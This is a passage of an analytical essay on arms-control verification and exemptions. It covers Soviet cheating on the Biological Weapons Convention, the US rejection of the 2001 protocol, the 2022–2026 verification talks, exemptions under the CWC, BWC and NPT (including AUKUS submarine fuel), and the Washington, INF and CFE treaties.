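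Having more declarations does not make them a much better check. Shearer and colleagues point to doubts about their accuracy and completeness, and say that they receive little analysis and that governments have not published many of them. Guthrie notes broad agreement that they contain too little detail to judge compliance. Nobody visits sites to verify them, and the Soviet Union submitted declarations in the late 1980s while running a secret programme.

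### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before it signed the ban in 1972, but its programme grew most afterwards. In 1973 the leadership approved a large expansion, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, whose medical and industrial work served as cover. By the 1980s the whole programme employed a commonly estimated 60,000 people at dozens of sites. It developed weapons and kept factories ready to produce them in wartime.

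The outside world learned about the Soviet biological weapons program through an accident and defectors. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The United States raised its suspicions in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. It did not take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

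Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. London and Washington pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it privately, while they needed his cooperation on much else. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992 and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year, on the new declaration form for past programmes, Russia admitted offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. American and British officials thought the admission left out a good deal. In September the three depositaries agreed to visit one another's sites, starting with civilian ones. The visits lapsed in the mid-1990s before any foreigners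 had entered Russia's military laboratories.

The episode fits the earlier reciprocity example rather well. The BWC had been in force for 17 years when Russia admitted cheating. A delay that long raises the example's threshold discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.96, so even a government that cared a great deal about the future would have gained by cheating.

The calculation favors the treaty because it assumes that a country will arm once it discovers its rival is cheating. The United States never rearmed after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Pasechnik's defection or Yeltsin's admission. That was sensible for a country that saw little use for biological weapons, but it meant the Soviet Union could cheat without losing the benefit of American restraint.

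Fear may also have been a motive. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. He said he changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme. A defector's account of his own motives needs some caution, and this belief was convenient for people whose careers depended on the work. The lack of inspections hid Soviet cheating from the United States. If others shared Alibek's belief, it also did harm by leaving the United States unable to prove that it had ended its own programme.

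Smaller powers also cheated. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it when it produced biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty gives inspectors, yet they needed about four years to make Iraq admit it.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

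These discoveries persuaded the parties to consider inspections after all. In 1991 they asked government experts whether verification was feasible. Two years later the experts reported that no single method would be enough but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

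The protocol would have created an organisation for the BWC somewhat like the OPCW. Parties would have had to declare their main defence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that further drafting could not save it. He gave three main objections:

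- The protocol would not catch or deter a determined cheat, because so many ordinary laboratories could do forbidden work.
- Visits would put American defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk.
- The text could weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment and microbes, which some developing countries wanted to abolish.

Supporters of the protocol, including several of America's European allies, replied that it did not need to catch every cheat, because it would force a cheating government to keep a false story consistent through years of declarations and visits, with some risk of exposure each time. The draft also let a host restrict what visitors saw, and chemical companies were already operating under the CWC's inspections. Its export provisions fell well short of what the critics of controls had asked for. Some supporters added that American negotiators had themselves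 insisted on weakening the visits they now criticized as weak.

The history of inspections partly supports both sides. The 1991 visits persuaded experts that the Soviet Union was cheating, despite Soviet denials, but a defector had already told the experts' governments where to look. Iraq's case suggests that inspectors can expose a programme if they have years, wide powers and a defeated government to deal with, but inspectors under the protocol would have had much less to work with.

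Given Coe and Vaynman's account of transparency and security, one would expect the objection about secrets from a powerful founder. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and an extensive defence programme, so equal rules would have exposed more American sites than any other country's. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on secret American research that the government described as defensive, including work that some arms control experts thought came close to breaking the treaty. Such projects would have been awkward to declare. President George W. Bush's administration was also hostile to multilateral agreements generally, and had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change a few months earlier.

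One government could end the talks because the negotiators worked by consensus. According to CBW Events (2025), the group could have carried on without the consensus rule, as several delegations wanted. At the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed abolishing the group's mandate, and the parties had to suspend the conference for a year. The consensus rule is formally equal because it gives every party a veto. In the OPCW, by contrast, a majority created an investigation team over Russia's opposition.

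### New talks on verification

The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when their ninth review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group meets for 15 days a year and covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and help for developing countries. It may recommend legally binding measures, but it too needs consensus.

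The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The annual meeting of the parties that December shrank to one day of procedural business. The official report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records that the parties adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work. According to CBW Events (2025), Russia blocked agreement, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave it open support.

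The United States had meanwhile appeared to change its position on verification. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Some analysts, including Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment, then outlined how AI might help with verification or with analysing declarations.

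The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, concluded that the president had no concrete system in mind.

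AI could compare the declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images far faster than a staff of four, and might find contradictions that people miss. But even a well-designed system would have less evidence about work inside a closed military laboratory, a problem that already limits the declarations. Software might help inspectors decide where to look, but they would still need to get inside the laboratory.

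In February 2026 the working group broadly agreed that the next review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification, but the parties disagreed about what it should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to confine verification to Articles I and II, which forbid the weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. The parties also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

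CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the same disputes returning in August. Eleven months after Trump's speech, the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding". India proposed that any verification apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner", which suggests that governments still care about equal treatment in inspections as well as in the ban. In recent sessions, Iran and Russia had objected to a draft that most delegations broadly supported. NTI adds that export controls, an issue in 2001, remained deeply contested.

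By the end of the August session, delegations had provisionally agreed 93.5 percent of the text, including almost all of the passage on what the verification talks might cover. That percentage overstates the progress, because none of those agreements counts unless the parties accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure could return the process to where it stood before that conference.

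The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that it could go to the tenth review conference in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The parties were due to set the conference's dates the following week. At best, the conference will approve new bodies for scientific advice and technical assistance, along with more talks about verification, but inspections would still be years away.

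### Cheating by the strong, or a norm that held?

One reading of this history is that an equal ban without checks mainly constrains honest states. The Soviet case fits this closely. The Soviet Union, a founder with vast secret resources, broke the treaty for its first 17 years and faced few consequences when others found out. The weapon's supposed uselessness doesn't explain why one founder disarmed while the other expanded its program, since both had accepted identical terms for the same weapon. They differed in how much they wanted it.

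Russia's later conduct also suggests that inspection matters. It destroyed its declared chemical weapons in front of the CWC's inspectors but never opened its military biological laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had declared its chemical stockpile, but an honest account of its biological programme would have meant admitting to years of treaty violations.

What governments say about biological weapons supports a more hopeful reading. Jean Pascal Zanders observes that no state claims to have them or to run an offensive programme. He cites a 2009 interview in which Bashar al-Assad came close to admitting that he had chemical weapons but flatly denied having biological ones. Guthrie calls it an "underlying success" that biological weapons did not become widespread, as many people had feared, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. No state is known to have used them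 on a large scale in war since the treaty took effect.

Denying a programme is easy, though, and the Soviet Union denied its own until the end. But a government that cannot admit to a weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it, which removes much of its use as a deterrent, and it has to hide the work from most of its own officials and scientists. That probably discourages states with only a mild interest in biological weapons. It did not discourage the Soviet leadership, which was able to keep the work secret and seems to have wanted the weapons for a major war, not for making threats in peacetime.

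It is harder to tell how much the treaty itself explains the weapons' rarity. States that found germs slow and unreliable might have rejected them without a treaty, as the United States did in 1969. The evidence that the norm restrains states would be stronger if the weapons became more useful and states still refused them. Guterres warned in his message that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to use biology destructively, so states may face that test.

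No one knows how well the norm is holding now. The US State Department has said in recent reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both governments deny. The BWC, unlike the CWC, does not give a party with such suspicions the right to request a challenge inspection.

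## Exemptions and limits on inspection in the three treaties

The CWC lets its parties request a challenge inspection, but none ever has. A 1998 American law would let the president refuse one in the United States. The CWC's ban applies equally to all parties, but they differ in what they must show outsiders. The BWC and the NPT have gaps too. Some come from the treaty texts and others from national laws or habit, and they have mostly favoured states with large armed forces.

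### Tear gas and germ defence

The CWC bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, because a ban on all of them would close much of the chemical industry. The treaty text published by OPCW lists four kinds of lawful purpose: peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

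The treaty also limits each party to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous kind, for work such as testing gas masks. It sets no such limit on tear gas. Each party must declare which riot-control agents it holds, but not how much, so inspectors cannot tell whether a stock is larger than the police could need.

The treaty also does not define law enforcement. The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* includes executions in the term. Russia applied the term much more broadly in October 2002, when its forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that using such aerosols is not a lawful form of law enforcement.

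The CWC bans tear gas in warfare because soldiers under attack cannot easily tell it from a lethal gas and may retaliate with something worse. Since 1975, the United States had allowed its forces to use tear gas defensively to save lives. According to Corn and Brenner-Beck's *Exploring U.S. Treaty Practice Through a Military Lens*, the Clinton administration accepted in 1994 that the treaty ruled this out wherever enemy combatants were present, even to rescue a downed pilot. Three years later, Senator John McCain threatened to vote against the treaty unless U.S. forces kept that option, and the administration gave way.

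The Senate made this one of 28 conditions for approving the treaty. Bill Clinton, as President of the United States, certified in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1997) that American troops could use riot-control agents even against combatants in three situations:

- peacetime operations in a conflict to which the United States was not a party, as in Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda;
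- peacekeeping with the host government's consent;
- peacekeeping in which the Security Council had authorised the use of force.

He argued that American forces in these situations would not be fighting intensely enough to trigger the laws of war. That is plausible for peacekeepers facing a crowd, but much less so for a pilot rescue in the middle of a war, which the 1975 policy still covered.

The condition won McCain's vote and perhaps others. Corn and Brenner-Beck think it damaged foreign confidence in America's commitment to the treaty more than any other condition did. Other armies can also use it as an argument, since a government can always describe its operation as something less than war, but there is little sign so far that any has done so. Russia has denied using tear gas in Ukraine and has not claimed a similar exception.

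The BWC's exemption for defence is looser still, because it sets no numerical limits. Article I lets parties keep germs and toxins of any type and in any quantity that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Researchers who test a vaccine need the germ it protects against, and those who want to predict an attack may conclude that they need something like the weapon.

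In 2001, *The New York Times* described several secret American projects. The CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, and its intelligence agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said that all this work was defensive, and the bomblets contained no live weapons agent. But Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention separately bans munitions designed to spread germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for defence. The United States would probably not accept the same explanation from Russia or Iran.

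Without this exemption there would probably be no BWC, since Nixon had kept defensive research when he gave up the weapons, and no government would have agreed to stop making vaccines. But the exemption also creates suspicion, because a defence laboratory and a weapons laboratory may hold the same germs, and no inspector can ask what they are for. Defensive stocks are also dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's defence laboratory in Maryland posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and that the anthrax came from that laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

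### Submarine fuel and AUKUS

The NPT requires safeguards on the material in the "peaceful nuclear activities" of parties without nuclear weapons. A submarine reactor is military but is not a weapon, so the treaty neither bans it nor requires safeguards on its fuel. Several countries that negotiated the treaty were interested in nuclear-powered ships and wanted to keep the option.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, deals with the gap. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives. It must promise not to make weapons with the material, agree with the IAEA on how long the exemption will last, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

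No state has used paragraph 14, but Australia plans to under AUKUS, the partnership it formed with Britain and the United States in 2021. Australia intends to buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later to build others to a British design. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Outside experts estimate that each reactor holds several hundred kilograms of it, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb.

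The three governments have tried to make diversion difficult. Australia is to receive the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a bomb, it would have to cut open a reactor and treat the fuel chemically in a plant it does not have. China objects that two nuclear-weapon states would be handing tonnes of bomb material to a non-nuclear one. The objection is not frivolous, though China has its own nuclear submarines and obvious military reasons for not wanting Australia to have any.

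Inspectors normally measure nuclear fuel to confirm that none is missing, but they are unlikely to measure the fuel in Australia's submarines because the design of naval fuel is among the best-kept American and British secrets. The arrangement that Australia began negotiating with the IAEA in 2023 will probably have to rely on seals and on checks that each reactor is still inside its submarine. Those methods might well be enough for Australia, which has opened all its other work with nuclear material to inspectors.

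They would be less reassuring elsewhere. Any non-nuclear party can use Paragraph 14 if it has its own enrichment plants or a nuclear power is willing to share its most sensitive technology with it. Brazil has enrichment plants and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In October 2025 President Trump said that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors, which would give it a reason to enrich uranium beyond the level that power stations need. If the IAEA accepts a light arrangement for Australia, demanding a much stricter one from Iran will be awkward.

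The exemption made it easier for governments with naval ambitions to join the NPT, and for half a century it did almost no harm because nobody used it. That may change when a country first uses it for a submarine.

### The American right to refuse

The American limits on CWC inspections came out of a fight over ratification. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. After the Republicans won the 1994 elections, the treaty's fate depended on Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who thought nobody could verify or enforce it. In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined.

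Corn and Brenner-Beck explain that if the United States had stayed out of the treaty, it would have lost its seat on the Executive Council and its place among the inspectors, and trade restrictions might have cost American chemical companies more than $600 million in business. The White House and Helms agreed on 28 conditions. The Senate voted down five more that would have blocked ratification, including one that would have delayed it until Russia ratified, and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Approval needed 67 votes, so the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it.

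In its resolution, the U.S. Senate (1997) claimed the right to attach reservations to the CWC, although Article XXII forbids reservations to the treaty's articles. Yet it also declared that the treaty served American interests "only if all State Parties are in strict compliance".

Two of the conditions limit inspections directly. One forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW uses accredited laboratories in many countries so that no government has to trust another's analysis, and the ban removes much of that protection. Under the other condition, if an owner refuses to admit inspectors, the government must first get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection.

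Congress put both rules into the 1998 law and added a power that was not in the Senate's conditions. Under section 307 (now 22 U.S.C. § 6727), the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after deciding that the inspection may threaten national security. Corn and Brenner-Beck describe this as a power to block challenge inspections, but the wording is broad enough to cover routine inspections too.

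The treaty allows only part of this. An annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, requires the host to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on searches and property. The warrants therefore have some basis in the treaty, at least when a judge grants them in time. The host may also take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation, and it must let inspectors into the site within a fixed period. It has no right to keep them out, so Section 307 goes further than the treaty, even though the section opens with a promise that any refusal will be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons".

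Another, less noticed exemption in the law frees American companies from reporting and routine inspections for mixtures containing less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

Two years later, India's Parliament passed a similar law, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which lets the government refuse an inspection that would harm national security or the country's economic interests. The Indian clause is narrower than the American one because it covers only chemical weapons production plants, but wider because it allows refusal for economic reasons. India also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad, and opponents of the American conditions had warned that other countries would follow the American example on this. The timing and the resemblance suggest that India copied the American provisions, but do not prove it.

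Neither government is publicly known to have used its power to refuse an inspection, and India destroyed its entire declared stockpile under inspection by 2009. So far, the exemptions have therefore mainly weakened the principle of inspection, because a party that wanted to turn inspectors away could point to a founder's law.

The refusal power also secured less in return than the Senate's conditions did. Congress created it eighteen months after the Senate had approved the treaty, so it cannot have been a concession made to win ratification. At most, it was a concession made to pass the implementing law, which the government needed before it could make private companies admit inspectors.

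### The inspection nobody has requested

Even without a special law, a host has a good deal of control over a challenge inspection. The annex calls this managed access. It works as follows:

1. The requesting state names the site and explains its suspicion. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
2. If the host dislikes the boundary that the requester has drawn around the site, it can propose a larger one that includes all of the original. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival.
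3. The two sides may argue about the boundary for up to another 72 hours. Meanwhile the inspectors watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.
4. Inspectors must get inside no later than 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

With the shortest notice, a host can therefore take five days to give inspectors access after hearing of the inspection. During the inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and shut down computers. It may let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose, and in exceptional cases may admit only one inspector to an area. It may also restrict chemical tests to the substances on the treaty's schedules and their breakdown products. Before the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, such a test could have missed them.

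In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it covers up is unrelated to the suspicion. Managed access is in effect an attempt to meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, by letting inspectors see enough to detect cheating without revealing enough to help an enemy.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that officials learned from practice inspections at British government sites that even the most sensitive building could admit inspectors in some form, provided that staff prepared it carefully. This weakens the case for a right to refuse inspections outright. If covering sensitive items and limiting access are enough to protect real secrets, a refusal mainly helps a government that has a violation to hide or simply dislikes being inspected.

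Yet no party has requested an actual challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay, but neither had requested one. Tucker gives three reasons for this caution: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

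The United States is partly responsible for the difficulty over intelligence. It is the country best able to supply evidence for an inspection, but another of the Senate's conditions made doing so harder. The condition bars the government from giving intelligence to the OPCW unless the administration has set up strict procedures, including removing anything that could reveal a source and getting approval from across the intelligence agencies. The director of central intelligence could waive the rule only for vital national interests.

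Fear of retaliation explains the lack of inspection requests less well than it seems to. Since 1998 an American president has been able to refuse a retaliatory inspection, so the United States should be more willing than other countries to request an inspection, but it never has. Refusing would be embarrassing, though, and that may be enough to discourage a request.

Practical limits probably matter too. An inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. In an exercise Tucker describes, 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection of a large chemical complex. The inspection needed 30 inspectors, flights had few seats, and the OPCW had to take the money from its routine inspections. A country that was cheating might also use several days' warning to move the evidence, and it would look innocent if inspectors found nothing. After the Salisbury poisoning,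 for instance, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples on British soil, where Britain controlled the site and could expect a result.

Governments have chosen never to request a challenge inspection under the CWC, although the Executive Council can stop one only by a large majority. The treaty's drafters designed these inspections for undeclared sites, which is where Syria hid much of its programme. Tucker reports that in 2002 some officials and analysts already feared that the right to request them would stop deterring violations if nobody used it soon. More than twenty years later, a state with a hidden stockpile has little reason to expect a challenge inspection.

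### Safeguards as a favour

Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only where they choose to. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar offer. West Germany, Japan and Italy had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors escaped. France, the Soviet Union and China made their own offers by the end of the 1980s.

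Under these voluntary agreements, a nuclear-weapon state draws up its own list of eligible sites and can remove sites from it, while other states open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA. The IAEA picks a few of the listed sites to inspect. It has little reason to pick more, because its inspectors are short of money and checking that a state with a lawful weapons programme is not making weapons would serve no useful purpose.

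The difference persists in the newer rules. In a 2013 speech, Rose Gottemoeller, then an American under secretary of state, said that the Additional Protocol "must be the standard" for verifying the NPT. The speech appears in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime at a Crossroads*, edited by Landau and Bermant (2014). The United States has had its own Additional Protocol in force since 2009, but unlike non-nuclear states, it may exclude any activity that it considers directly significant for national security.

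Johnson's offer helped to bring in West Germany and Japan, the two countries whose restraint probably mattered most to the superpowers and their neighbours. The offer required little of the United States, but it did more to equalise the paperwork than the obligations. The complaints about one-sided inspection that Tannenwald describes have continued since.

### Seats for the powerful

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology as members of the next one. In practice it fills thirteen seats this way, and the five nuclear-weapon states always hold five of them. India, which refused to join the NPT, usually holds another and so helps decide whether NPT members have broken their agreements.

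The five nuclear-weapon states have no veto on the IAEA's board, but they hardly need one, since the safeguards on their own plants are voluntary. Their seats give them a permanent say over the safeguards on other countries' plants. In exchange, the IAEA keeps the support of the countries with the most money and expertise, which it could not easily do without.

In return, non-nuclear states won a smaller privilege, the NPT's review conferences. In the same collection, Harald Müller explains that these were a concession to governments that doubted the disarmament promise and worried about how inspections would affect their nuclear industries. The treaty required only one such conference, but the parties went on to hold them regularly.

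Powerful states have to keep winning their seats on the OPCW's Executive Council, which puts pressure on them that a guaranteed seat would not. In 1997, one of the Clinton administration's arguments for ratifying the CWC was that the United States could otherwise lose a place on the council for at least a year. Russia has since lost its seat.

### A price worth paying?

Defenders of exemptions argue that they are needed to get important states to join, and that a treaty with some awkward gaps and all those states in it is better than a perfect one without them. A chemical ban without the United States would have left out one of the two largest arsenals and much of the world's chemical industry. Eight senators could have kept the United States out by switching their votes, and the conditions on tear gas, samples and warrants helped to keep their support.

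Critics answer that if each government decides for itself which inspections threaten its security, the duty to admit inspectors binds only those that would admit them anyway. Weak states may also be unable to use such exemptions. Iraq faced sanctions and air strikes when it obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it was a defeated country under orders from the Security Council, not a party relying on the CWC.

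Both arguments are right, but about different exemptions. Every party may have vaccines, gas masks and police tear gas, and this was part of the original bargain, so these exemptions leave the treaty symmetric even where they create suspicion. The American power to refuse inspections is much harder to defend, because it came after ratification and protects little that managed access does not. It has probably not concealed a chemical arsenal, but it lets the founder with the most to inspect refuse inspection entirely, which is close to the privilege that an equal treaty was supposed to remove.

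| Exemption or limit | What it bought | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Riot-control agents (CWC) | Police use for all; McCain's vote for ratification | Stocks of unknown size; a loophole for operations short of war |
| Defensive research (BWC) | American participation and freedom to make vaccines | Suspicion that no inspector can settle |
| Naval fuel (NPT) | Easier membership for states interested in nuclear ships | Weapons-grade uranium outside normal safeguards; a precedent for others |
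| American ban on exporting samples (CWC) | Support in the Senate | Less independent analysis; a similar rule in India |
| American power to refuse inspections (CWC) | At most, the 1998 implementing law | An example for others; a duty that the president can set aside |
| Managed access (CWC) | Military acceptance of inspections at undeclared sites | Up to five days' warning and limits on what inspectors see |
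| Voluntary safeguards (NPT) | Help in winning over West Germany and Japan | A lasting grievance about one-sided inspection |
| Designated seats (IAEA) | Money and expertise from nuclear powers | Permanent influence for states that face few inspections themselves |

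## Other treaties whose founders bound themselves

Other arms treaties that bound their founders are of two kinds. In some, rival great powers limited one another, and these broke down when one side no longer liked the balance the treaty had fixed. In others, middle powers such as Canada and Norway banned a weapon that the United States, Russia and China insisted on keeping. These bans have kept nearly all their members, but five countries bordering Russia have recently left the landmine ban.

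### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the total tonnage of their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided naval power. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years, and scrapped or cancelled dozens.

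The Washington treaty was only partly symmetric. It limited all its founders, so each could answer cheating by building more ships, but it set the limits at different levels. Japan had asked for 70 percent of American tonnage and got 60 percent. The American delegation could safely hold out for the lower figure because codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's instructions to its negotiators. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories, which left Japan with the strongest fleet in its own waters.

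The caps on capital ships held for as long as the treaty lasted, but the rivalry shifted to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. At a 1930 conference in London, the three largest naval powers extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's naval staff opposed the deal, and later that year a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed it through.

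Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty. At the next London conference it demanded the same upper limit for every navy, and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. This is probably the closest case in this field to a great power leaving a treaty over unequal terms.

But equal fleets would have given Japan command of the western Pacific, because it could keep all its ships there while the United States and Britain had to spread theirs across several oceans. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933. A government intent on expanding in China would probably have wanted more ships whatever the ratio.

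Under the treaty's terms, one country's notice ended the agreement for all five at the end of 1936, so no navy had to stay within its limits once a rival was free to build. This rule resembles the grim strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under the NPT, the BWC and the CWC, by contrast, one party's withdrawal leaves the other parties' obligations unchanged.

### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The terms were identical, but the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy. By 1991 it had eliminated 1,846 and the United States 846.

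Inspectors watched the destruction and could visit former missile sites at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Such access was unusual between rivals, but the treaty provided for it only until 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and it later dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Inspections had stopped years before the alleged tests, so the case does not show that intrusive inspection fails. Continuing the inspections might not have exposed the missile, because inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen a cruise missile made at another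 factory.

Both governments had also come to resent that states outside the treaty could build the missiles it banned, and the ban became less attractive to them as those states did so. China had built a large force of these missiles, which American officials gave as another reason for leaving. Russia had complained in 2007 that countries near its borders were acquiring them. That year, Russia and the United States invited other states to join the ban, but without success.

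### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, set the same limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties destroyed more than 50,000 weapons and inspected one another's forces.

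The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the CFE treaty took effect, and several of its members later joined NATO. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also joined NATO, but they had never become parties to the treaty, so its limits did not apply on their territory. In 1999 the parties agreed on a new version with a ceiling for each country, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

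Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023. NATO members then suspended their own participation, so the treaty's limits had collapsed before New START expired.

Equal terms can become unequal without anyone cheating, as happened with the CFE treaty. It set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and then the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Bans on chemical and biological weapons do not have this problem, because every member's limit is zero, whatever its alliances.

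### Lippert's comparison of 22 agreements

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) compares 22 European agreements on conventional weapons made since the First World War. Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, in which the researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 on its outcome and on several conditions. Software then looks for combinations of conditions that go with success or failure.

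Lippert used four conditions: rivalry between great powers, national limits on weapons or troops, a demilitarised area, and an outside body with authority to run the agreement. He scored success mainly by how long an agreement lasted:

- 0 for up to 10 years;
- 0.4 for 10 to 20 years;
- 0.6 for more than 20 years, if it then broke down;
- 1 if it is still in force, developed into a similar agreement, or became unnecessary because the rivalry ended.

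He treated these as guidelines and adjusted for context, such as whether the parties later went to war over the matter in dispute. Thirteen agreements scored 1, four scored 0 and five fell in between. The full successes include the demilitarisation of Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands, and the Belfast Agreement.

Agreements that set national limits on rival great powers, with no demilitarised area and no strong outside body, were one of the two kinds that tended to fail. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval treaty of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE treaty were of this kind. By Lippert's scores, the eight agreements that set national limits on rival great powers average 0.48, while the seven between such rivals without national limits average 0.86.

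However, those seven agreements mostly required less of the great powers. Leaving a few islands unfortified is a much smaller sacrifice for a navy than scrapping its battleships. Downs and colleagues would expect the shallower promises to last longer.

Lippert did not test whether equal terms matter, but his scores allow a rough comparison between limits that victors imposed and limits that rivals accepted for themselves. He repeated the scoring with a slightly different set of 19 agreements in his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025).

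| Agreement | Whose forces it limited | 2024 score | Thesis score | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties after the First World War | The losers' | 0.4 | 0.5 | Germany openly rearmed in 1935 |
| Treaties after the Second World War | The losers' | 1 | 0.5 | The Cold War overtook most of the limits |
| Washington Naval Treaty | All five founders', at different levels | 0.4 | 0.5 | Japan gave notice |
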